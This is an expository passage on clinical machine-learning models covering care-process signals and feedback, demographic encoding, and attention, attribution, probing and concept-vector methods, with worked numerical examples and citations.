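A model that has learned to recognise a doctor's suspicion gives that doctor little new information. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a condition with a poor prognosis and orders a test. The result is normal and the doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor responds to the score by investigating further, the extra orders become new inputs to the model.

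The five-feature regression behaves this way for the invented patient. It predicts an 8.7% risk without an antibiotic order. If that worries the doctor enough to order the drug, the predicted risk rises to 13.6%, although the patient's condition hasn't changed and the treatment may help.

The weight on that feature also goes out of date. The model learned the weight of 0.5 from records in which doctors ordered antibiotics on their own judgement. Once the model's scores prompt some of the orders, an order is weaker evidence that a doctor saw something wrong at the bedside, and 0.5 is too high. Retraining on the new records can make things worse. If the warnings work, the patients who triggered them survive, and the next model learns that patients like them are at low risk. This is the same error as in the asthma example, but here the earlier model's warnings cause it.

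Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore propose the charge-only results as a minimum standard. They argue that a model meant to guide individual decisions should beat those results, and that its developers should show the improvement comes from data that don't already contain a clinician's judgement, such as raw images. They also suggest that if a charge-based model predicts low risk for a patient and a model that uses the patient's lung scan predicts high risk, either the doctor or the scan model has probably missed something, and someone should look again.

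### When a care-process signal is legitimate

Whether a signal is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out in another set of slides that the pneumonia model with the asthma effect is good for a health insurer, which only needs to know who dies under the care that patients actually get. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues make a similar case for models used to plan staffing and beds. Agniel and colleagues argue against treating these signals as noise, because a test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, information that the record often doesn't contain in any other form.

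The strongest evidence for this reply is CONCERN, an early-warning system that deliberately uses nurses' behaviour. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it calculates a patient's risk every hour from signs that nurses are watching the patient more closely, including how often and when they assess the patient. In a randomised trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, NEJM Journal Watch reports, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

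CONCERN avoids part of the feedback problem because it passes information from one group of staff to another. A nurse who checks a patient more often already suspects a problem, but the doctor may not know. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, an earlier paper on the system, notes that other staff rarely view the comments in which nurses record their concerns.

The reply does assume that practice stays the same. Pike (2026) tested this assumption in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, using three nested sets of hand-built features to predict death from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care. Pike trained all the models on 7,762 patients at the Boston hospital. The table gives their AUROC on later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals.

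| Features | Same hospital, later years | 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patient's measurements helped in both places, but the timing and frequency of measurements helped only at the original hospital. When Pike trained models on the multi-hospital data instead, timing and frequency improved predictions both at hospitals left out of training and in Boston. They still helped when the training sample was cut to 7,762 patients. Pike's explanation is that variety in measurement habits matters more than the number of patients, though the two databases also differ in other ways.

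Pike also deleted three quarters of the measurements at random, to imitate a hospital that measures less. The model with timing features then did worse than the one without them. Retraining the model with timing features on the reduced records restored its advantage but made it worse on complete records.

This matters for learned features because so many networks are trained on data from a single source. When Wornow and colleagues reviewed 34 foundation models of patient records in 2023, most had been pretrained on a small public dataset or on a single health system. Curiosity's use of data from 310 health systems should help, but even varied past data doesn't cover changes that the model itself causes.

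### Can the data separate illness from care?

Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that no number of records is enough, on its own, to sort a network's features into those about the body and those about the hospital.

Illness and hospital habits are hard to separate even within a single hospital. Doctors order a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe infection, mainly when they suspect sepsis, so untested patients' levels are unknown. Software often stores a placeholder such as −1 for these patients, which records the doctor's decision not to test. Tokens also record testing decisions. A learned feature that responds to "lactate, top band" also responds to the fact that someone ordered the test, and no analysis of the records can determine how much of its predictive value comes from the result and how much from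 the decision to test.

Shahin and colleagues use a small example to show why comparing hospitals fails to separate illness from hospital habits, even if biology is the same everywhere and habits differ. At one hospital 30% of patients have sepsis, and at another 70% do. At both, 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others die. A learned feature that flags sepsis is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it.

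| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among the flagged | 230 | 510 |
| Death rate among the flagged | 67.6% | 77.3% |

Sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals, but flagged patients die more often at the second, by 9.6 percentage points, because a smaller share of its flags are false alarms. The same numbers could also arise if every flag were correct and the hospitals treated sepsis differently. Both explanations fit the observed data exactly, so collecting more of the same data can't show which is right. Equal death rates wouldn't prove that the biology is the same either, because differences in patients and in care can cancel out.

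Information from outside the records can settle the question. Shahin and colleagues show that giving every patient at both hospitals a reference test for sepsis would do this. Giving everyone two imperfect tests would also work if sepsis is either present or absent, the tests' errors are independent of each other and of the outcome, and their error rates are the same at both hospitals. Changing who gets a test, by protocol or at random, would also help. These conditions are hard to meet. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* describes a hand-built index of wear on the body. All 707 of its patients had a blood pressure reading, but 57% had no result for a standard diabetes test and 99% had none for a common marker of inflammation.

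### Sex, race and other demographic information

Learned features can also encode a patient's sex or race even when the model was not given either. A patient's diagnoses can reveal their sex, as they did in BEHRT. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts an attribute from the learned features. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports that a probe predicted sex from a CT model's features with an AUROC of 0.999. After a second network altered the features to hide demographic information, the AUROC fell to 0.669, which is better than chance, and the features still predicted lung cancer well.

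A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or that anyone is worse off. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, therefore uses probes to test how strongly the features encode each demographic attribute, and separately compares how often the model calls sick patients healthy in different groups.

Race is harder to interpret than sex because the label is a product of the care process. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which tests whether race can be recovered from language-model representations of clinical text, warns that registration fields can be incomplete and noisy and can vary between institutions. A probe trained on these fields learns to predict the race recorded at registration, which may be wrong.

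Models of coded records have had little checking. *FoMoH* (2025), the earlier version of Jeanselme and colleagues' paper, lists what developers measured for nine models, including BEHRT and MOTOR. Developers tested all nine for how well they rank patients and two for calibration, but only MOTOR for fairness.

A model can also treat groups unequally without encoding race or sex. In the pneumonia data, the model predicted lower risk for patients who had no blood urea nitrogen test. If a group has worse access to care and doctors test its members less, the same pattern makes them look healthier than they are. Removing all information about group membership from the features would not correct that error.

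## Do attention weights and attribution scores show what drove a prediction?

The pneumonia researchers noticed the asthma effect because one of their systems learned it as a readable rule. A deep network has no readable rules and its learned features have no names, so researchers have mostly tried to explain networks by tracing each prediction back to entries in the patient's record. An attribution is a score for how much one input contributed to one prediction. Some networks compute attention weights, which look like attributions, while calculating the risk. For others, a separate method calculates attribution scores after training.

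### RETAIN: weights for visits and codes

In *RETAIN* (2016), Choi, Bahadori and colleagues designed a network for sequences of visits, each containing a set of codes. An ordinary recurrent network mixes all the visits into one hidden state. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to compute weights, and does the rest of the calculation by adding and multiplying.

Two recurrent networks process the visits from the latest to the earliest. One gives each visit j a single weight α, and these weights add up to 1 across visits. The other gives each visit a list β, with a weight between −1 and 1 for every coordinate of the embeddings. If e is the embedding of a code and w the weights of the final logistic regression, then

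contribution of code k in visit j = αⱼ × Σ (w × βⱼ × e)

where the sum runs over the coordinates. The invented example below has two visits and two coordinates. Both output weights are 1.

| Visit | Code | α | β | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin disorder | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.2 × (0.5 + 0) = 0.10 |
| 2 | Irregular heartbeat | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.4) | (2, 1) | 0.8 × (1.6 + 0.4) = 1.60 |
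| 2 | Heart valve disease | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.4) | (1, 2) | 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.28 |

The contributions add up to 2.98. Adding a constant of −4.1 gives −1.12, which corresponds to a heart failure risk of 24.6%. Like the products in the five-feature regression, these numbers account for the whole prediction.

The contributions do not show what would happen if a code were absent, because the weights α and β also depend on the codes. Removing the irregular heartbeat while holding the weights fixed lowers the risk to 6.2%. But if the visit weights became 0.4 and 0.6 without this code, the skin disorder would contribute 0.20, the valve disease would contribute 0.96, and the risk would be 5.0%.

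Choi and colleagues trained RETAIN to predict heart failure from 18 months of codes, using 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both had an AUROC of 0.871, and a logistic regression had 0.790. The regression was a weak baseline because its inputs were counts of each code with no time windows. Still, the result suggested in 2016 that a network could be interpretable without losing accuracy.

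Choi and colleagues' evidence for interpretability was a single patient, who had skin problems for some time and then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted heart failure risk of 24.7%, and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the risk to 9.0%. Adding two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the original record lowered it to 21.7% and shrank the contributions of the heart codes in the last visit. Choi and colleagues took this as a sign that proper medication can reduce the patient's risk. But the network learned only how often patients with those drugs on record developed heart failure, so this is the same mistake as reading the antibiotic weight in the regression as an effect of the drug.

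### Highlights on a hospital chart

Rajkomar and colleagues published a widely reproduced picture of this kind. The patient was the woman with metastatic breast cancer, whose record contained 175,639 tokens. Twenty-four hours after admission, the network estimated her risk of death at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% for the conventional score. She died ten days after admission. The picture highlights entries with high attention weights, including fluid and infection around the lungs, the antibiotics she received, a nursing score for pressure ulcers and the brand name of the chest tube.

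Rajkomar and colleagues produced the highlights with separate attention networks, each trained on one type of data, such as notes or nursing records. They separated the data because the same fact often appears in several places; a drug order may also be in a note. The highlights therefore show which notes mattered in a network trained only on notes, but not how much a network with all the data relied on notes rather than drugs. They called the case a proof of concept.

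Several highlights also record what staff had done, whereas the strongest predictors in the conventional score (albumin, blood urea nitrogen, pulse and white blood cell count) are all measurements of the patient. Mayampurath, Sanchez-Pinto and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern with a different method in *Combining patient visual timelines with deep learning to predict mortality*. They turned the first 48 hours of each stay into an image with one row per variable, trained an image network on it, and computed a heatmap. For a patient who died, the areas for interventions and diagnostic tests were brightest, and laboratory results were among the least important.

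If the heatmap is right, that network depended heavily on care-process signals. Mayampurath and colleagues blanked one random pixel in each image, which left the AUROC at 0.91, but this does not show whether the bright areas mattered more than the dark ones. They did not check the heatmap by removing the bright areas.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common assumption that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the output. They used recurrent networks that process text and then average the vectors from all positions, weighted by attention. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from the Boston hospital, one to find patients with a diabetes code and the other to separate acute from chronic anaemia.

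They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. On the diabetes summaries, the rank correlation between weights and gradients averaged 0.38 for patients with the code and 0.47 for the others, where 1 means the same ranking. In a simpler network that handled each word separately, the correlation was 0.68. It was probably lower in the recurrent network because the vector at each position also contains information from the surrounding words, so the weight on a position does not apply to that word alone.

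Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different attention weights should give different predictions. In one negative film review, the network put most weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this test detaches the attention weights from the network that computes them. An average film review has 179 words and the model gives a single output, so it is easy to find other weights that give the same answer. A fair test needs a whole network, trained normally, that predicts as well with different attention weights. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

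Their own tests gave mixed results. Forcing equal weights on every word barely changed performance on two sets of news articles, so the learned weights could explain little about those predictions. On the diabetes summaries, it lowered F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, from 0.775 to 0.706. They then imposed a trained network's attention weights on a much simpler model that processes each word separately. The table gives the simple model's F1 with each set of weights. The adversary is a second network trained to match the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible.

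| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple model's own | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On diabetes, the original network's attention weights helped most, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were just as useful on anaemia, though, and other versions of the adversary matched the original network's F1 on both tasks with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this should give pause to anyone who wants one true account of a prediction from attention weights.

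Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the tests on hospital notes in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. Attention raised a recurrent network's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year and from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission. A logistic regression on word counts scored 0.82 and 0.70. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients, at 0.24 to 0.49.

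The team also replaced the attention weights of a trained network with weights from the word-count regression. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80 for death and from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission, and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery. A doctor could therefore see two quite different sets of highlighted words for nearly the same prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that these weights only noisily predict how important an input is to the model's decision. Ranking the weights by their gradients worked better than ranking them by size. This matters more for transformers than for RETAIN, because a transformer has no single weight per token. BEHRT computes 72 tables of weights for every patient, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

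### Shapley values and integrated gradients

*Order in the Court* (2021), a study of disagreement between explanation methods, cites researchers who question the need to focus on attention when dedicated attribution methods exist. Two of these methods are especially common in clinical work.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Suppose a model gives an average patient a 2% risk of death. A rise in creatinine alone takes the risk to 5%, an antibiotic order alone takes it to 4%, and both together take it to 15%. The credit for each input depends on which comes first:

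| Order | Creatinine adds | Antibiotic adds |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine first | 5 − 2 = 3 points | 15 − 5 = 10 points |
| Antibiotic first | 15 − 4 = 11 points | 4 − 2 = 2 points |
| Average | 7 points | 6 points |

The scores add up to 13 points, the difference between 15% and 2%. For n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the size of the set, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called their version SHAP. They showed that among methods that add up one score per input, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions, one of which is that the scores sum to the prediction.

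The scores don't show how the inputs combine. A model that predicts 9% for creatinine alone, 8% for the antibiotic alone and 15% for both would produce the same scores of 7 and 6 points, although its two inputs act separately. In the first model, 8 of the 13 points arise only when both inputs are present.

Integrated gradients start from a baseline record x′, which stands for the absence of information, and move in a straight line to the real record x. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define the score for input i as

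(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and software approximates it with a few dozen steps or more. In the example, suppose the risk in percent is 2 + 3c + 2a + 8ca, where c (creatinine) and a (the antibiotic) go from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). At a fraction t of the way along the line, the gradient for creatinine is 3 + 8t, which averages 7. The gradient for the antibiotic is 2 + 8t, which averages 6.

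The two methods agree here only because of the formula for the points in between. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they differ, in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0), and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each number half. They admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

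Medical codes raise a further difficulty because an antibiotic order, for example, is either in the record or not. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* handles this by moving along the line between embeddings and adding up the scores of each token's coordinates, but the intermediate points don't correspond to anything a record can contain.

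### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks sensible to a clinician. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. The asthma rule was faithful but medically absurd, and its absurdity alerted the researchers to the problem. A method that produced only plausible explanations would have hidden it.

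Studies of clinical models often check only whether explanations are plausible. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, predicted readmission for 736 heart failure patients and gave each of 105 features an attention weight. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, had one of the ten highest weights for every patient, and they cited its agreement with clinical guidelines. Their network shared only three of its top ten features with a logistic regression that predicted almost as well (AUROC 0.684, against 0.691 for the network). Each list might be faithful to its own model, but agreement with guidelines doesn't show whether it is.

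Attribution that looks plausible also needs to be compared with chance. *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) reports that 80% of the attribution in one task fell inside the annotated sounds. Those sounds took up 70% of the recordings, so attribution scattered at random would have put about 70% there.

### Testing faithfulness by deletion

The usual test of faithfulness deletes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how far the prediction falls. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces to work on image heatmaps, averages the fall over successive deletions:

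AOPC = 1 / (L + 1) × Σ from k = 0 to L of [f(x) − f(x without its k highest-ranked inputs)]

In the Shapley example, deleting creatinine first lowers the predicted risk from 15% to 4%, and deleting the antibiotic as well lowers it to 2%. The falls after zero, one and two deletions are therefore 0, 11 and 13 points, and their average, the AOPC, is 8.0. Deleting the antibiotic first gives falls of 0, 10 and 13 points and an AOPC of 7.7, so the ranking with creatinine on top scores slightly better. Two related measures are comprehensiveness, the fall after deleting the top inputs, and sufficiency, the change after keeping only those inputs.

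It is hard to know what to put in place of a deleted input. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may fall only because the network has never seen anything like the altered input. In the Curiosity scheme, ceftriaxone takes the three tokens J01, DD and 04. Deleting only J01 leaves a fragment that never occurs in a real record, so the response to it is weak evidence of how the network uses antibiotic codes.

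Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, compare three kinds of deletion: removing the event, replacing its value with the median in the training data, and replacing it with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable. They prefer the last as the most realistic. Applied to the invented patient's creatinine of 1.9 in the five-feature regression, with an assumed median of 0.9, they give:

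| What happens to the 1.9 | Predicted risk | Fall from 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4.3% | 9.3 points |
| Replaced by the median, 0.9 | 3.7% | 9.9 points |
| Replaced by the nearest value, 1.1 | 4.5% | 9.1 points |

The choice among the three deletions hardly matters here because a logistic regression responds smoothly to strange inputs. A network may not respond smoothly. Removing the event erases both the result and the fact that someone ordered the test, while the two replacements erase only the result. In the pneumonia data, a missing blood urea nitrogen test lowered the predicted risk, so removing the event there would have mixed the effect of the result with that of the doctor's decision to order the test.

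AOPC also depends on the model. Suppose a second model predicts 15% if the antibiotic appears in either the orders or the notes, and 2% if it appears in neither. Deleting either entry alone doesn't change the prediction, and deleting both lowers it by 13 points, so the AOPC is (0 + 0 + 13) / 3, or 4.3, for every ranking. The score is lower because the two entries are redundant in this model, not because the explanation is worse. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found in *Normalized AOPC* that such differences make comparisons between models unreliable. They rescale each score by the lowest and highest values possible for the model, which can radically change the results.

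### Correlated inputs and very long records

In the model with the duplicated antibiotic, deleting one entry at a time gives both entries a score of zero, although together they account for the whole rise in risk. Shapley values give each 6.5 points. With ten copies, each would get 1.3 points, and a clinician looking at the top of the list might not see the antibiotic at all.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected prediction given the known inputs. This is hard to compute, so most software assumes that the inputs are independent and fills in the unknown ones with values from other patients. For the invented patient, this can produce a latest creatinine of 1.9 and a highest creatinine of 1.1, which is impossible. The scores then depend partly on the model's predictions for impossible combinations of values.

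Longer records make these problems worse. The woman in Rajkomar and colleagues' chart had a predicted risk about 17.6 percentage points above the overall death rate of 2.3%. Suppose an attribution method gave the top 20 tokens 0.3 points each, or 6 points in total. The other 11.6 points would be spread over more than 175,000 tokens, averaging under 0.0001 points each. A list of the top 20 would look convincing but leave out two thirds of the increase in risk. Adding up the scores by drug, test or day helps, but people must choose the groups, and their choice can change which items rank highest.

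Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute, because they depend on every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have about a million subsets. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* uses integrated gradients instead, because the number of steps does not grow with the length of the record.

The effect of deleting one token is also hard to measure when risks are simulated, as Curiosity's are. The deletion would usually change the risk by far less than the random error of the estimate, so researchers would have to run many more simulations for each deletion to detect the effect.

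### Which methods do best on clinical sequences?

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, compared six interpretation methods on diagnosis codes and laboratory tests from the Boston hospital. They trained three networks to predict death, three to predict length of stay and three to predict diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For about 1,000 patients per task, they combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one score and counted how often each method beat the others. They included a baseline that highlights inputs at random.

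| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weighted by gradients | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The first method works only on the six combinations whose network has attention layers. LIME fits a small linear regression to the network's predictions on altered copies of the record. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input in a single pass. GIM adjusts the gradients to correct for self-repair. In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate when an earlier part changes, which makes an important input seem unimportant.

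Attention did well when combined with gradients, which fits Serrano and Smith's result from text. Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention weights, so their result does not support highlights like those on Rajkomar and colleagues' chart. Three of the six methods sometimes did worse than random, and a hospital that picked one of them from a software library would have no warning. The counts also come from only nine combinations, and the score has the same problems as other deletion tests. In Yeo and colleagues' tests, a method based on sparse autoencoders had the highest AOPC on four of five networks, ahead of attention, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP for sequences.

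Fan and colleagues call SHAP computationally infeasible because explaining all 137,778 patients in the death task would take about 300 hours. That is roughly eight seconds per patient, which is too slow for auditing a whole population but fast enough for explaining one prediction on a ward. SHAP's lower faithfulness is the better reason to avoid it. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

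Even good methods can disagree about the same prediction. In the lung-sound study, attention weights and occlusion (covering parts of the input in turn) both highlighted a low band of frequencies near the middle of the recording, while integrated gradients concentrated on single patches. For normal recordings, occlusion attributed most of the prediction to frequencies that a filter had already almost removed. The network may have used what remained of them, or covering them may have created an input unlike any in training, and the scores alone don't show which.

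### Which inputs mattered, and what the features mean

Attribution scores are most useful for finding inputs the model should not rely on. If a comfort-care order or a diagnosis code from after discharge has a high score in many patients, the developers have probably found leakage, and they can confirm it by retraining without that input. The scores only have to be accurate enough to suggest which input to remove. This use does not establish whether clinicians make better decisions when they see the scores.

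A high score for "creatinine, band 10" does not show what the network has learned about creatinine. The network might have a feature for failing kidneys, for patients whom doctors test often, or for a mixture of the two, and any of these could give the token the same score. Scores for many patients can narrow the possibilities, for example by showing that the token matters only in patients with repeated tests, but someone still has to guess what the feature represents.

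Scoring the learned features instead of the inputs does not solve this. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions, and integrated gradients meet that condition for the tokens. They don't meet it for individual embedding coordinates, because rotating the embeddings and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes each coordinate's score but leaves every patient's predicted risk the same.

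## Can learned features be matched to concepts clinicians already use?

Attribution scores highlight entries in the record, but clinicians still have to guess how the network used them. Other researchers have looked inside the network for concepts clinicians already use, such as kidney injury or infection. At first they trained networks and then named the learned features. Later they searched for concepts chosen in advance, and then designed networks that must compute named concepts before making a prediction.

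### Naming features after training

Lasko, Denny and Levy (2013), in *Computational Phenotype Discovery Using Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied levels of uric acid, a waste product that can rise in both gout and acute leukaemia. For each of 4,368 people with one disease or the other, they estimated a continuous curve through scattered test results. They then trained an autoencoder, without using the diagnoses, to rebuild 30-day pieces of these curves from 100 features, most of them close to zero for any one piece.

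The learned features looked like simple shapes, such as ramps, spikes and steps. A logistic regression on them separated gout from leukaemia with an AUROC of 0.972. Eleven features that an expert had designed for this task reached 0.974, and the average uric acid level alone reached 0.932.

The learned features therefore predicted as well as the expert's, but there was little evidence of what they meant. Lasko and colleagues argued that the shapes looked sensible and that nothing in their method forced the features to be smooth, although the training curves were already smooth. They reported no ratings by outside clinicians. They found clusters within each disease and suspected that these mostly reflected differences in treatment.

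In *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Medical Concepts*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) asked clinicians to judge what their network, Med2Vec, had learned. Med2Vec learned an embedding of 200 numbers for each of 28,840 codes from a children's hospital system in Atlanta. For the 100 most common diagnoses, two experts from the hospital rated the five nearest diagnoses, drugs and procedures in the embedding as related (2 points), possibly related (1) or unrelated (0). The average rating was 1.34, with 1.59 for diagnoses and 0.95 for drugs. The experts did not rate neighbours from any other method, so it is hard to tell whether 1.34 is good.

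The team also gave clinical names to single coordinates. This usually fails because a representation can be rotated freely, but Med2Vec limits the possible rotations by not allowing negative values. The rotation shown earlier, for example, is not allowed because it turned (0, 1) into (−0.8, 0.6).

To name a coordinate, Choi and colleagues listed the ten codes with the highest values on it. One list included cerebral palsy, quadriplegia, wheelchair management and a muscle relaxant, and "congenital paralysis" is a fair name for that coordinate. Another list had six joint problems, one epilepsy code, a blocked brain artery, a brain scan and a test for blood in the stool. They wrote that this second coordinate "clearly represents medical codes related to epilepsy" and explained the joint pain as a result of convulsions, but a reader could just as well name it "joint pain". They showed only six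 of the 200 coordinates, chosen for their role in a model of illness severity.

### Probing for a known condition

It is easy to invent a story for a feature after seeing it. Probing avoids this because researchers choose the concept first. To look for kidney injury, for example, they freeze the network and fit a linear probe to its hidden state h:

probability of kidney injury = s(w · h + b)

Here s is the sigmoid function, and w · h is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. The concept can be spread over many coordinates, because the weights w combine them. Rotating the hidden state doesn't change the answer if w is rotated the same way.

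As with sex and race, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose the invented patient's representation, (1, 2), has a third coordinate that is 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for everyone else, and the final regression gives it a weight of zero. A probe can detect diabetes perfectly, but the predicted risk of death is 13.6% whatever the third coordinate is. Pretraining makes this likely, because a network that has to predict every next code needs information about diabetes to predict metformin, whether or not a later model of death needs it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in experiments on language that networks encode properties their task does not require.

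When a probe fails to find a concept, the result is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too simple to find what is there (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A more complex probe, however, may work out something that the network itself never uses (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021).

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between what a probe could detect and what a model did. The study gave a general language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 400 short patient cases, of which 144 were hazardous. The model flagged 45% of the hazardous cases, while a probe on its hidden state separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the 45% depends on the model's threshold for flagging a case, while AUROC is calculated across all thresholds.

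The probe's task may also have been easy. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether the physician wrote the case would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

One way to test whether a classifier relies on a concept is to remove the concept from the features and retrain. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) removed age and sex from the features of models for eye photographs and chest X-rays. This lowered the AUROC for disease in all 12 combinations of model and task, by up to 0.09.

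The loss may occur because the classifiers treat older-looking eyes as diseased, or because glaucoma changes the eye the same way ageing does, so that removing age also removes signs of the disease. Sharma therefore paired each sick patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Among these pairs the loss almost disappeared, which suggests that the classifiers had used age and sex as shortcuts.

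### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a network's prediction responds to a concept, without retraining anything. It has five steps:

1. Collect records that show the concept and comparison records that do not.
2. Run both groups through the trained network and store the hidden state a at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the groups. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector v, which points towards the records that show the concept.
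4. For each patient, compute how fast the prediction changes as the hidden state moves along v. If h is the rest of the network, this directional derivative is S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.
5. Report the share of patients for whom S is positive, and repeat the procedure with random groups to see what share arises by chance.

The first three steps amount to a probe, and the fourth adds the link to the prediction. In the small example, the representation is (1, 2), the weights are 0.5 and 0.4, and the risk is 13.6%. Suppose the vector for infection is (0.6, 0.8). Moving along it changes the sum at a rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 and the risk at a rate of 0.136 × (1 − 0.136) × 0.62, or about 0.073. A step of length 0.1 therefore adds about 0.7 percentage points. S has the same sign for every patient in a logistic regression, but its sign can differ between patients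 in a deep network, so the method reports a share.

The paper that introduced TCAV, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), tests the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores. For grade 1, aneurysms that point to a more serious grade also had high scores, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the results wanted to adjust the model to give those aneurysms less weight.

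Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, adapted the method to records that change over time. They trained a recurrent network to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using 80% of 47,296 intensive-care patients from the Boston hospital and keeping the rest for validation and testing. Its AUROC on the test patients was 0.798. They built each vector from hidden states in a window of time, usually the 24 hours before the injury. They matched the concept and comparison patients on factors including age, sex, length of stay and death in hospital, and shuffled the labels 1,000 times to measure how well a classifier does by chance.

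| Concept | Could a classifier find it? | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury itself | Yes, with high accuracy | Always positive |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys | Yes, less accurately | Small and unclear |
| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Yes, AUROC 0.69 to 0.73 | Some |
| Sex | No, AUROC 0.45 to 0.62 | No usable vector |

The kidney injury concept was deliberately circular, to check that the method works at all. Mincu and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with known answers, and it gave the correct ones. They warned that the network might still use sex even though the method did not find it. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the antibiotics vector may represent the suspicion, the infection or both.

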